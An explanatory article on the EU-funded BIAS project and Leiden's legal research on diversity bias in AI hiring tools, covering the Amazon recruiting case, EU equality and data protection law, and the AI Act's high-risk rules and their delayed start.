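# Eduard Fosch-Villaronga and the BIAS project on AI in hiring

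## The BIAS project and Leiden's part in it

BIAS, in full *Mitigating Diversity Biases of AI in the Labour Market*, was a European research project on the artificial intelligence (AI) that employers use to recruit and manage workers. It ran from November 2022 to October 2026 and was funded by Horizon Europe, the research programme of the European Union (EU). Diversity bias is systematic disadvantage based on characteristics such as gender, ethnic origin, age or disability. Nine institutions took part, including Leiden University in the Netherlands. Eduard Fosch-Villaronga, a legal scholar who studies the regulation of robots and AI, led the Leiden team, which did legal and ethical research, surveyed workers and assessed the trustworthiness of the project's own software. Carlotta Rigotti, a researcher on the team, is the first author of its main legal papers and the survey paper.

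### What AI does in hiring

Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga (2024), in *Fairness, AI & recruitment*, divide the work that AI simplifies or takes over from recruiters into four functions. In outreach, software looks for potential applicants by placing a vacancy where it will draw the most responses, as a banner, pop-up, email or text message. In screening, it sorts applications and extracts skills, and sometimes personality traits, from candidates' CVs or social media pages. In assessment, candidates may play games that serve as tests, or record a video interview. Some products analyse the tone of voice, facial expressions and choice of words in these videos, according to *Using AI to promote equity in the job market*, a lecture by the project's coordinator (Søraa, 2025). Coordination covers the tasks in between, such as scheduling interviews and answering candidates' questions through a chatbot.

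People are involved at every stage, since developers choose the data and recruiters run and oversee the software. But a mistake at one stage can lead to mistakes at another. Assessment results can affect how long a new employee stays in the job, which is one of the things developers train outreach and screening software to predict.

Employers adopt these tools mostly to save time and money. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds, cites a survey by the software company Sage in which 24% of companies used AI for hiring. That figure comes from the project's original description, so it is several years old and probably too low by now. Some scholars also hoped that software would be less biased than people, which was reasonable because people discriminate a good deal. Søraa cites a finding that applicants in Norway were 25% less likely to get an interview if their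 names did not sound Norwegian. He also lists a Belgian experiment in which researchers sent out paired applications, and the younger candidate in each pair was on average 64.3% more likely to get an invitation than the older one.

The same findings explain why the hope can fail. To build a screening tool, a developer typically collects old applications, along with some record of who did well, and uses them to train a model to identify features associated with success. The tool then scores new applications on those features. If recruiters preferred men in the past, features common in men's CVs will be associated with success, and the scores will repeat that preference even though nobody wrote a rule about gender.

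The standard example is a tool that Amazon built and abandoned. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) described how a team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, created 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past CVs. The tool gave candidates one to five stars. The company had received the CVs in the training data over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 it had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". They favoured verbs that were more common in male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

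Amazon's engineers edited the models to ignore these terms. But the models could still have discriminated based on other terms, and with 50,000 of them, there were too many to check each one for a correlation with being a woman. The company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

The case illustrates the mechanism well, but it is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Dastin relied on five anonymous sources and reported no measured rate of discrimination. The sources also said that the models often recommended unqualified candidates for all kinds of jobs, with almost random results, a fault that retellings tend to omit. It is unclear how much the tool affected anyone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Rigotti, Puttick and colleagues therefore go further than the reporting supports when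 they write, in *Mitigating Diversity Biases of AI in the Labor Market*, a short paper from the project's first year, that the tool "was demonstrated to systematically discriminate against women".

Their paper is more useful on how bias can enter a hiring tool even when the employer's own records are clean. Training a capable text model takes a lot of data and computing power, so makers of recruitment software often build on a ready-made one. This may be a large language model or a set of word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. If the text contains stereotypes about, say, nurses and engineers, the numbers reflect them, and a hiring tool built on the model can inherit them. Much of the project's technical work concerned this kind of inherited bias. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024), the project's main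 public paper on the subject, describes tasks that drew on interviews, surveys and workshops to find out which prejudices to look for in each country.

Current products also have more basic problems. In July 2026 the campaign group Privacy International published *Humanless Resources?*, a report on its test of two recruitment platforms. The group found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts, and that generic CVs written by AI scored higher than CVs written by people, even though the AI versions left out obvious information. Neither finding shows bias against a protected group, but applicants from any group have reason to complain about the procedure if their score changes from one attempt to the next.

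### Aims, partners and money

Leiden University's *BIAS* lists three ways the project set out to address this. The partners would build the Debiaser, a prototype for finding and reducing bias in AI-assisted selection of applicants. They would also do long fieldwork among employees, personnel managers and developers, and train the people who make and use such systems. Most earlier research on bias in language models dealt with English, but the partners chose to work on Dutch, Estonian, German, Icelandic, Italian, Norwegian and Turkish, among others.

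Roger A. Søraa, a professor of science and technology studies at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim, coordinated the project. Mascha Kurpicz-Briki of Bern University of Applied Sciences led the technical work. The other partners, besides Leiden, were the University of Iceland, Smart Venice, LOBA, Crowdhelix, Digiotouch and Farplas.

The grant agreement number is 101070468. Leiden University's *Horizon Europe funding for eLaw on project BIAS to mitigate diversity biases* puts the grant at €4.7 million, while Søraa's lecture puts the total size of the project at €4.2 million. The difference may have to do with Bern, which took part as an associated partner and, according to the BIAS project, was funded by the Swiss government.

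The project has reached its planned end, which Bern University of Applied Sciences' *BIAS* gives as 31 October 2026. The partners scheduled a closing conference in Leiden for 2 and 3 September, which Leiden University's *BIAS Conference* (2026) called the "grand finale".

The project's results have come out unevenly. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, an official account of the work up to April 2025, the most significant results were to come later in the project, including open-source software modules for finding and reducing bias. In June 2026 the partners offered a public demonstration of a recruitment platform and a free online course for personnel staff, developers and civil society organisations, according to Crowdhelix's *Tackling Bias in AI Recruitment* (2026). The written record is less complete. In January 2026 the list of public results in CORDIS's *Mitigating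 Diversity Biases of AI in the Labor Market* had five papers and final reports on the workshops and the conduct of the interviews, but only preliminary reports on the survey and the trustworthiness assessment. The final trustworthiness report and a report on which software the partners would release were due in the project's last month.

### The team at Leiden

Leiden's team belongs to eLaw, the university's Center for Law and Digital Technologies, where Fosch-Villaronga is an associate professor and director of research. He had worked on diversity before BIAS began, and he chairs a Leiden initiative on AI systems that classify people by gender. In BIAS he led the group on ethical, legal and societal aspects. Rigotti was a postdoctoral researcher on the team. The English version of Leiden University's page *Carlotta Rigotti* gives her that title, while the Dutch version calls her an assistant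 professor.

Under the original plan, eLaw was to survey workers across Europe about diversity bias in automated employment decisions and assess the trustworthiness of the AI system that the partners were building. It took on a third task in the part of the project on stakeholders and their needs, where Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga reviewed the literature on fairness in AI recruitment. Their 2024 article grew out of that review, according to Leiden University's *New publication on fairness, AI and recruitment* (2024). The ethnographic fieldwork was a shared effort across five countries, and the methods for measuring bias in language models came mainly from Bern. Findings from those two parts of BIAS are not Leiden's, even where Leiden's papers use them.

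According to Leiden University's *Horizon Europe BIAS & AEQUITAS sister projects join forces*, Leiden also agreed to cooperate with AEQUITAS, a sister project, on research into workers' experiences. AEQUITAS gives developers a platform for testing AI tools for unfairness.

At a machine learning conference in Lausanne, Fosch-Villaronga told an audience of engineers and researchers that the design of AI has profound effects on society. He argued that it therefore needs what Leiden University's *The BIAS project at the Applied Machine Learning Days in Lausanne, Switzerland* calls a "socio-technical participatory effort", which takes into account technical, social, economic, political and legal considerations and the views of the people the system will affect. He presented the project's own work as an example, starting with a literature review of what others had tried, followed by interviews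 on how professionals thought and a survey of what workers and the public worried about.

In 2026 he sat on a panel in Brussels about technical standards for fair recruitment, which made a similar argument. According to Leiden University's *Experts call for fairer AI recruitment during BIAS Project panel at CPDP* (2026), the speakers held that bias in hiring tools also comes from organisational culture, old inequalities and assumptions about what a suitable candidate looks like. If that is right, engineers cannot remove it by cleaning a dataset, and those who write the standards need to hear from worker representatives, equality bodies and affected communities as well as technical experts. The Amazon case fits this view, because the engineers could delete a word, but the tool's standard for a good candidate still came from ten years of applications, mostly from men.

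In the Leiden University interview *Eduard Fosch Villaronga*, he also points out that the human rights treaties on discrimination against women and on people with disabilities both have provisions against harmful stereotyping. He says these obligations apply to businesses, including the AI industry, as well as to states. This is a broad reading, since it is states that sign treaties and are formally bound by them.

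Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga acknowledge some of the difficulties with the call for participation. It is hard to identify the right representatives, balance them against one another and accommodate competing interests. In the 2024 article, they assert that the benefits to society far outweigh these difficulties, but a literature review could hardly have tested that claim. A better test is whether workers and recruiters told the designers anything they would not otherwise have known, and whether the tool changed as a result.

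### The law and the evidence

Three bodies of EU law matter most for the team's argument. Equality law forbids employers to treat applicants worse because of protected characteristics such as sex, ethnic origin or age, or to use neutral-looking rules that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, requires employers to process applicants' data fairly and restricts decisions that software makes alone. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for AI systems according to their risk and classes most tools for selecting applicants as high-risk.

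In the project's last months, the team was still discussing whether these laws, taken together, protect applicants. Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga sat on a panel in Dublin in 2026 that addressed this question for the GDPR, the AI Act, the EU's directive on platform work and the Digital Omnibus, a recent legislative proposal (Leiden University, *The BIAS project at ICONS'26 in Dublin*, 2026).

Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga analysed legislation, court rulings and the scholarship on both. To learn the views of people in the labour market, the project team interviewed personnel managers and AI developers and ran a survey, for which the partners sought at least 4,000 workers. The team also drew evidence from designing the Debiaser. Leiden's lawyers and the project's computer scientists tried to build the values of affected people into the tool from the start, and they checked it against ALTAI, a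 self-assessment questionnaire for trustworthy AI from the European Commission's expert group.

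## What fair hiring means in equality and data protection law

Under EU law, employers are expected to treat applicants fairly, but the law has no single definition of fairness. In their 2024 article, Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga asked how applicants, recruiters and lawyers each understand fairness, and whether those views agree closely enough to guide the people who build and use hiring tools. They conducted a scoping review, which maps what others have written on a subject, and collected no data of their own. They do not report their search terms, databases or rules for choosing studies, so readers cannot tell how much of the literature they covered.

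### How applicants and recruiters judge fairness

Applicants want their skills and effort to count, and they want recruiters to treat them with respect. But a rejected applicant rarely knows who else applied, and so cannot easily judge whether the result was right. According to the studies in the review, applicants therefore judge mostly by procedure, using four main criteria:

- **Job relatedness:** the employer considers only information that bears on the job.
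- **Consistency:** every applicant goes through the same process.
- **Opportunity to perform:** applicants get a chance to show what they know and can do.
- **Objectivity:** the assessment relies on relevant, impartial criteria and not on a recruiter's personal opinions.

Software can do well on one of these and badly on another. Amazon's tool put every CV for a given post through the same model, but it penalised the word "women's", which had nothing to do with the job. The platforms that Privacy International tested were not even consistent, since they gave identical CVs different scores.

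The studies disagree about how applicants see AI. Many applicants dislike it because they feel they have less control over the outcome. In one study, participants accepted that people are biased but still preferred them to AI as the "devil they knew". Other studies found that people who often face discrimination at work expect AI to make hiring fairer. An average across all applicants can hide this difference, which concerns the people equality law is meant to protect.

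Researchers have paid less attention to recruiters. The few studies that Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga found suggest that recruiters think of fairness as a good match between a person's abilities and the job's tasks, which mainly serves the employer. In one of these studies, Koivunen and colleagues found that recruiters valued a diverse workforce, but that this aim could clash with a team's habits or culture.

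The two authors argue that every hiring decision involves values, so the applicant's idea of fairness should have priority because the applicant is the weaker party. This is a moral argument that a literature review cannot settle. The two views also overlap, because job relatedness and fit both depend on what the job requires. And applicants compete with one another, so a rule that helps one may keep another from getting an interview. The argument is strongest where all applicants share an interest against the employer, such as knowing how a tool scored them.

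### Direct and indirect discrimination

Three EU directives cover discrimination in recruitment. One deals with racial and ethnic origin, one with sex, and one with religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of such a characteristic. In *Feryn* (2008), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that an employer discriminated directly by stating publicly that he would not hire people of a certain ethnic origin. Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga think that hiring software will rarely discriminate this way, because developers are unlikely to program it to give lower ratings to women or to an ethnic group. They expect indirect discrimination, which works through neutral-looking rules, to be more common.

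To illustrate such a claim, suppose a tool screens 300 applications for a warehouse job. It invites to interview 60 of the 200 applicants from group A (30%) and 12 of the 100 from group B (12%), so group B's rate is two-fifths of group A's. At group A's rate, the tool would have invited 30 people from group B, 18 more than it did. If group membership made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such rounds.

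A rejected applicant from group B would have to show that the law protects the group and that a neutral-looking practice, here the use of the tool, put its members at a particular disadvantage. She would not have to prove intent. Once she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the employer.

The figures in the example would probably be enough for that, but EU law sets no numerical threshold. Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga cite Weerts and colleagues, who argue that meeting a single threshold or fairness metric does not amount to compliance, because equality law serves too many purposes.

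The employer could argue that only qualified applicants should be compared. Suppose the job requires a forklift licence, which everyone in group A has but only 50 people in group B have, including the 12 the tool invited. The invitation rates among qualified applicants are then 30% for group A and 24% for group B, and chance could easily explain that gap. But the licence requirement excludes half of group B, so the employer would have to justify the requirement too.

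Alternatively, the employer could accept the comparison and defend the tool. It would have to show that the tool is a suitable and necessary means to a legitimate aim, such as finding people who will do the job well. Evidence that the scores predict performance would help show suitability, but it would not show necessity if another test predicted performance equally well and produced a smaller gap.

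In practice, the claimant's main difficulty is getting the figures, because she sees only her own rejection. In the *Meister* case of 2012, the CJEU held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a court may take into account an employer's refusal to disclose any information. In her doctoral dissertation at the University of Turku, *AI and Algorithmic Recruitment Systems under EU Law*, Parviainen (2026) suggests that courts could shift the burden of proof on less evidence when a tool is opaque and technically complex. She points out that this would help only applicants who manage to bring a case.

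### Proxies, unlisted groups and combined characteristics

Proxy discrimination arises when neutral data stands in for a protected characteristic, as an address can for ethnic origin. Predictive models are prone to it because they use anything that correlates with the result being predicted. Even if the address is deleted, other data may correlate with ethnic origin, and Amazon's engineers had a similar problem.

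Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga place proxy discrimination beyond the current scope of equality law, which goes too far for proxies of listed characteristics. In the invented example, the claimant could probably rely on the gap between the groups without knowing which data had caused it. The CJEU also dealt with discrimination by neighbourhood in *CHEZ* (2015), where an electricity company had put its meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district. The court held that the directive on racial and ethnic origin could apply, and that a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma could rely on it.

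Groups that the directives do not list are harder to protect. Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga draw here on the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whose examples include single parents, homeless people and people with similar web histories or mouse movements. Some of these groups may be protected through a characteristic that the directives do list. Most single parents are women, so a practice that disadvantages single parents may be indirect sex discrimination. People with similar mouse movements have no such link to a listed characteristic, and they do not know that they form a group.

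The two authors want lawmakers to consider new protected grounds and groups. Such protections could help homeless people, but no legislature can list in advance every group a model might form.

Intersectional discrimination results from a combination of characteristics, so checking one characteristic at a time can miss it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a tool invites 40 of 100 older men, 20 of 100 older women, 20 of 100 younger men and 40 of 100 younger women. The rate is 30% for men, women, older applicants and younger applicants, yet older women are invited half as often as older men. According to Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga, EU courts have traditionally refused to combine grounds, for example in one case about sex and disability and another about age and sexual orientation. Computer scientists can test for combinations, for example with a fairness criterion by Foulds and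 colleagues that the review describes. But a test result is of limited use to a claimant if the court considers only one ground at a time.

### Fair processing and impact assessments

Article 5 of the GDPR requires employers to process applicants' data fairly. Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga explain that the processing should match what applicants can reasonably expect, have no unjustified negative effect on them and leave them able to exercise their rights. The article also requires employers to use data only for specified purposes, collect no more than they need and keep it accurate. An employer that searched applicants' social media pages for signs of their personality could breach several of these principles.

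Under Article 35, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment when its processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. It must identify the risks and plan how to reduce them. The two authors expect most hiring tools to require an assessment. For the employer in the first example, a good one would include a trial run to compare the invitation rates before the tool rejected anyone.

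But companies normally keep the assessment internal, and the data protection authority sees it only on request. Applicants therefore cannot use it, and lawmakers learn little about what works. Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga regret that no shared collection of assessments exists.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's introductory text gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. It has been less clear whether the article applies when software only produces a score and someone else acts on it.

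The leading judgment, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is about credit scoring. It is usually called *SCHUFA*, after the German agency that had scored the claimant, OQ. A lender refused her a loan after receiving negative information from the agency. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method. It kept the factors and their weights secret, and said its customers made the decisions.

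The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On a narrower reading, neither company would have had to explain the result properly, because the agency would not have made the decision and the bank would not have known how the agency calculated the score. The CJEU also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies even if the person concerned does not invoke it.

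Under the judgment, a score counts as a decision only if it plays a determining role, which is narrower than Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga's reading that the mere act of scoring is a decision. In the first example, if a recruiter reads only the 72 applications that the tool selected, the tool has in effect decided the other 228, because nobody has looked at them. If she reads all 300 and treats the score as one factor among several, Article 22 probably does not apply. A legal commentary on Mondaq adds that the human reviewer must actually reflect on the decision, not just appear to.

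Article 22 of the GDPR allows a fully automated rejection if it is necessary for entering into a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant has given explicit consent. When an employer relies on necessity or consent, it must at least let applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Consent is a doubtful basis in hiring, since applicants may fear they won't get the job if they refuse.

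A later judgment set out what people can learn about such decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let people understand which of their data the assessment used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but telling people how far different data would have changed the result may help. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

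A rejected applicant could thus find out that she was not invited to an interview because of a gap in her CV. She would still not know the invitation rates for men and women, which she would need for a claim of indirect discrimination.

The law on automated decisions is still changing. Westphal's *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring* (2025) reported that another Austrian case, about an online retailer's risk scores, was on its way to the court. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would also make automated decisions easier, according to *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) by AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi noted that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop the change to Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position on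 21 October but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

### Objections to relying on the GDPR

Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga report several objections by the legal scholar Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who argues that many organisations do not comply with data protection law and that the authorities are overworked and have limited power to impose sanctions. His point about workload is more convincing than his point about sanctions, since their review describes the authorities' powers to audit companies, order corrections and impose substantial fines.

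He also points out that the GDPR covers only personal data, so it may not apply to a predictive model that identifies nobody. This matters most while a developer is building a tool, because an employer that uses the tool to score a named applicant is processing personal data. A further objection is that the GDPR's open norms are hard to apply, and that complex models are hard to explain even for a company that wants to explain them.

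The GDPR can also make it harder to test for bias. Article 9 generally prohibits the processing of especially sensitive data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. This protects applicants from employers who might use the data against them, but nobody can calculate rates such as 30% and 12% without knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Explicit consent is one exception, with the weakness already described, and the AI Act has since added a narrow one for bias testing. Sex and age are not on the Article 9 list, so an employer that wants to compare men with women, or older with younger applicants, has to follow the GDPR's ordinary rules but does not need an exception.

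### Whether fair procedure protects applicants

Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga conclude that the laws they reviewed all treat fairness as mostly a matter of procedure and aim to correct an imbalance of power. This describes the GDPR fairly well, since it mainly sets out what employers must assess, explain and offer.

It is less accurate for equality law. The two authors write that this law concerns how employers treat applicants during the process, not the hiring decision. But a claim of indirect discrimination starts from results, such as the 30% and 12% in the first example. Procedure becomes relevant when the employer has to justify those results. Employers do not have to invite every group at the same rate, but they may have to explain a large difference.

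The authors call the apparent agreement "somewhat illusory", because people can accept the same procedural requirements but understand them differently. They warn that pursuing procedural fairness can draw attention away from the rights it should protect. The employer in the example could write an impact assessment, tell applicants about the tool and offer human review to anyone who asked, and still invite only 12% of group B.

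The review does not identify an employer where this happened, so the warning is plausible but untested. Procedure can also help applicants, because an assessment that records invitation rates gives an authority or a court evidence that a claimant usually lacks. How much procedure helps them depends largely on whether it requires someone to check the results.

Parviainen interpreted the EU rules on recruitment systems one by one and came to a more pessimistic conclusion. She found that EU law bans only a few uses outright, such as social scoring, and allows most others under vague conditions. The vagueness is also a problem for employers, who cannot be sure they are complying.

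Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga see the law's lack of a shared definition of fairness as the central difficulty. Parviainen puts more weight on enforcement. No authority systematically checks these tools before employers use them, and applicants rarely have enough information to notice a violation. EU labour law helps little, since most of it applies only after someone is hired. If Parviainen is right, a clearer definition would help applicants less than Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga imply in their 2024 article. Both works are legal analyses and don't measure how often employers break the rules.

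Even an applicant who wins a case may receive only money, because the job has usually gone to someone else. Parviainen thinks that court rulings and official guidance could reduce the uncertainty for employers, but that adequate protection for applicants would require new legislation.

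## Hiring tools as high-risk systems under the AI Act

Parviainen's complaint that no authority systematically checks hiring tools before employers use them remains true under the AI Act. The Act requires a check before a tool goes on sale, but the tool's maker carries it out.

This method comes from product safety law. The legislator sets broad requirements. The provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, shows that the system meets them. The deployer, here usually the employer, must then use it properly. An employer that builds its own tool, as Amazon did, is both provider and deployer.

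### Which tools are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas. Point 4 deals with employment. Point 4(a) covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, such as those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. Point 4(b) covers systems for managing existing workers.

Article 6(3) makes an exception for a listed system that does one of four limited things:

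- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the matter
- prepares for an assessment that comes later.

The exception does not apply to any system that profiles people, which means automatically processing their personal data to evaluate things like work performance, reliability or behaviour.

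Suppose the warehouse employer with 300 applicants buys a tool that reads their cover letters, predicts how well each writer would do the job and ranks them. A recruiter then reads the top 72. The tool evaluates candidates, so it falls under point 4(a). The European Commission's *Employment*, a web page of examples for companies, includes a closely matching system that scores applicants' written answers and produces a ranking used to decide who gets an interview.

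A hiring tool can be high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, and human involvement does not change that purpose. By contrast, Article 22 of the GDPR usually does not apply if a recruiter genuinely reviews every application.

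None of the four exceptions takes the tool out of the high-risk category. On the Commission's reading, a tool that assigns scores or ranks does more than a narrow procedural task, and one that evaluates each applicant does more than prepare for an assessment. Nobody had assessed the letters beforehand, so the tool has no earlier human assessment to improve or compare. Even if an exception applied, the tool would still be high-risk, because predicting how well a particular applicant will work is profiling.

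The Commission's other examples show where it draws the line:

| Tool | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Targets job advertisements at particular social media users | High-risk | It affects who learns of the vacancy |
| Checks applicants' professional accreditation in an official register | Exempt | It only confirms a fact |
| Organises information from CVs in a searchable database | Exempt | It does not assess anyone |
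| Schedules interviews | Exempt | It deals only with logistics |
| Helps a candidate adapt her CV to a vacancy | Outside point 4(a) | The candidate uses it, not the employer |

Some exempt tools differ only slightly from high-risk ones. A CV database that recruiters can search is exempt, but a tool that searches such databases and returns a shortlist of people who match a recruiter's criteria is high-risk. Many products could do both. The draft guidelines would treat the combination as one system, so a provider could not avoid the duties for high-risk systems by splitting a ranking tool into modules that look harmless on their own.

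Software that looks for bias can also be high-risk. The Commission would exempt an audit that uses anonymised data on past hiring decisions, but not one that evaluates the personal characteristics of individual recruiters, because that is profiling.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned a few practices outright, including emotion recognition in the workplace. The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, so the ban probably covers software that infers an applicant's emotions from her face in a video interview. It probably does not cover software that infers them from a typed cover letter, since the Commission does not regard typed text as biometric data.

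Providers decide for themselves whether an exception to the high-risk category applies, but they must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, can overrule them and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* concludes that the exception offers employers "limited relief".

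The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission published them in May 2026 only as a draft. Secure Privacy (2026), a company that sells compliance software, expected a final version by the end of the year.

### What providers and employers must do

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set the requirements for the cover letter tool itself. The provider has to identify and reduce risks throughout the tool's life, document how it works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The provider also has to give employers instructions that state how accurate the tool is. Article 10, which matters most for discrimination, requires the training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative. The provider must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures against them.

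The Act does not define "appropriate" with a number. A provider that found invitation rates of 30% for group A and 12% for group B would have to respond, but the Act does not set a maximum allowed gap.

Under Article 43, the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance. The provider then signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the tool and registers it. The Act provides for outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems.

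Article 26 requires the employer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the employer controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them, but it does not have to tell them their score.

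Testing for bias often requires sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, that the GDPR restricts. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, but not employers, even though employers have the real applicants and may cause the bias themselves, for example by setting a poor selection criterion. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an EU regulation amending the Act, added Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers, such as employers, and to other AI systems.

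The permission applies only where the processing is strictly necessary, and the original safeguards remain. Among other things, the company must restrict access to the sensitive data, delete it after correcting the bias, and show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The warehouse employer may now have a legal basis for comparing invitation rates by ethnic origin. But Article 4a does not require applicants to state their origin, and an employer that does not want to know the rates can choose not to calculate them.

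The Omnibus also relaxed a general duty on companies, which no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently, but only have to take measures that support their learning. A separate, stricter rule covers the competence of people who oversee high-risk systems.

### When the duties start

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties, but the Omnibus on AI, adopted on 8 July 2026, changed that date. The Omnibus on AI is separate from the Omnibus proposal on the GDPR.

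According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2 December 2027 is the new date for the rules on classifying Annex III systems, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of their providers and deployers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated by its research service in October 2026, gives the same date. The wider permission to test for bias took effect earlier, because the legislators wanted providers to be able to test while they prepared. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists it among the changes in force by the end of July.

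In late August, EURES (2026), the EU's own job mobility service, was still giving jobseekers the old date, which could easily mislead them.

The delay's effect may also last longer than sixteen months. Under Article 111, a system placed on the market before the duties start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using an older ranking tool after December 2027 without the duties applying to it. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether retraining a model counts as a significant change.

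The legislators attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and procedures, which together had made compliance more burdensome than expected. That is a reasonable argument for companies that did not know how to comply. But the legislators also promised in the Omnibus not to reduce the level of protection, and for sixteen months applicants will lack protections that the original Act would have given them.

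### What *Law and AI in Hiring* proposes

In *Law and AI in Hiring* (2026), published in the labour relations journal *ILR Review*, Rigotti, Potocka-Sionek, Antonio Aloisi and Fosch-Villaronga ask whether, and how far, risk-based regulation can adequately protect job applicants' fundamental rights. They treat the EU as a reference point for the rest of the world and read the AI Act alongside data protection, equality and product safety law.

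They argue that regulation can work better if it connects risk management with the protection of rights by involving the groups affected. They propose fundamental rights impact assessments, standards that stakeholders help shape, and co-determination, which gives workers' representatives a say in the employer's decisions. These measures could make compliance "meaningful accountability" instead of a box-ticking exercise.

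The Act includes part of each proposal, but none of these parts comes close to giving applicants or workers a real say over a private employer's hiring tool.

#### Standards

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, and providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the law it supports. Such standards are especially important for hiring tools because providers assess their own compliance. If a standard specifies how to test a ranking tool for bias, most providers will probably run only that test.

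By October 2026, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC had published one of the standards, on quality management, and the others were still in development. The Commission had requested them in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, the organisations missed the first deadline in April 2025 and a second that August.

The content is thus still open to influence, so the panel on fair AI recruitment at the CPDP 2026 conference in Brussels had a practical purpose. Fosch-Villaronga spoke alongside Irene Kamara (Tilburg University), Adam L. Smith (AIQI Consortium) and Rania Wazir (Leiwand.ai). Leiden University reports that they discussed how standards could turn principles such as fairness and non-discrimination into concrete practices and move beyond technical benchmarks. Their call to include equality bodies, workers and affected communities is well justified. For instance, an equality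 body knows what people complain about, and a worker representative may know how recruiters actually use a ranking, information that engineers are unlikely to find in a dataset.

Trade unions and consumer groups can help draft European standards, but national standards bodies vote on them. Wider participation could also slow work that has already missed two deadlines.

A more basic objection is that a standard cannot settle a question of rights. Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. They were writing about machinery, but the point also applies to hiring. A standard can specify how to measure the gap between 30% and 12%, how large a sample to use and what to record, but a court would ultimately have to decide under equality law whether a forklift licence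 or a predictive score justifies the gap. A tool with a CE mark can comply with the AI Act and still discriminate unlawfully.

This objection limits what standards can do, but it is not a reason to leave the standards to engineers. Choosing which groups to compare and which errors to count affects people's rights, even if it looks technical. Without a shared test, each provider would also make that choice alone.

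#### Impact assessments

A fundamental rights impact assessment examines, before use, how a high-risk system may affect people's rights. Under Article 27, the deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, how it may harm them, how people will oversee it and what the deployer will do if harm occurs. The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results.

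Most private employers do not have to do this assessment. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that ranked cover letters would need an assessment, but the warehouse company would not. A bank would need one for its credit scoring system but not for the tool it uses to hire staff.

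Even where the duty applies, Article 27 does not require the deployer to consult anyone. The Act's introductory text says only that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) also calls the assessment "far less of a red light" than its counterpart in data protection law, where an outside authority can stop a plan if the risks are unacceptable.

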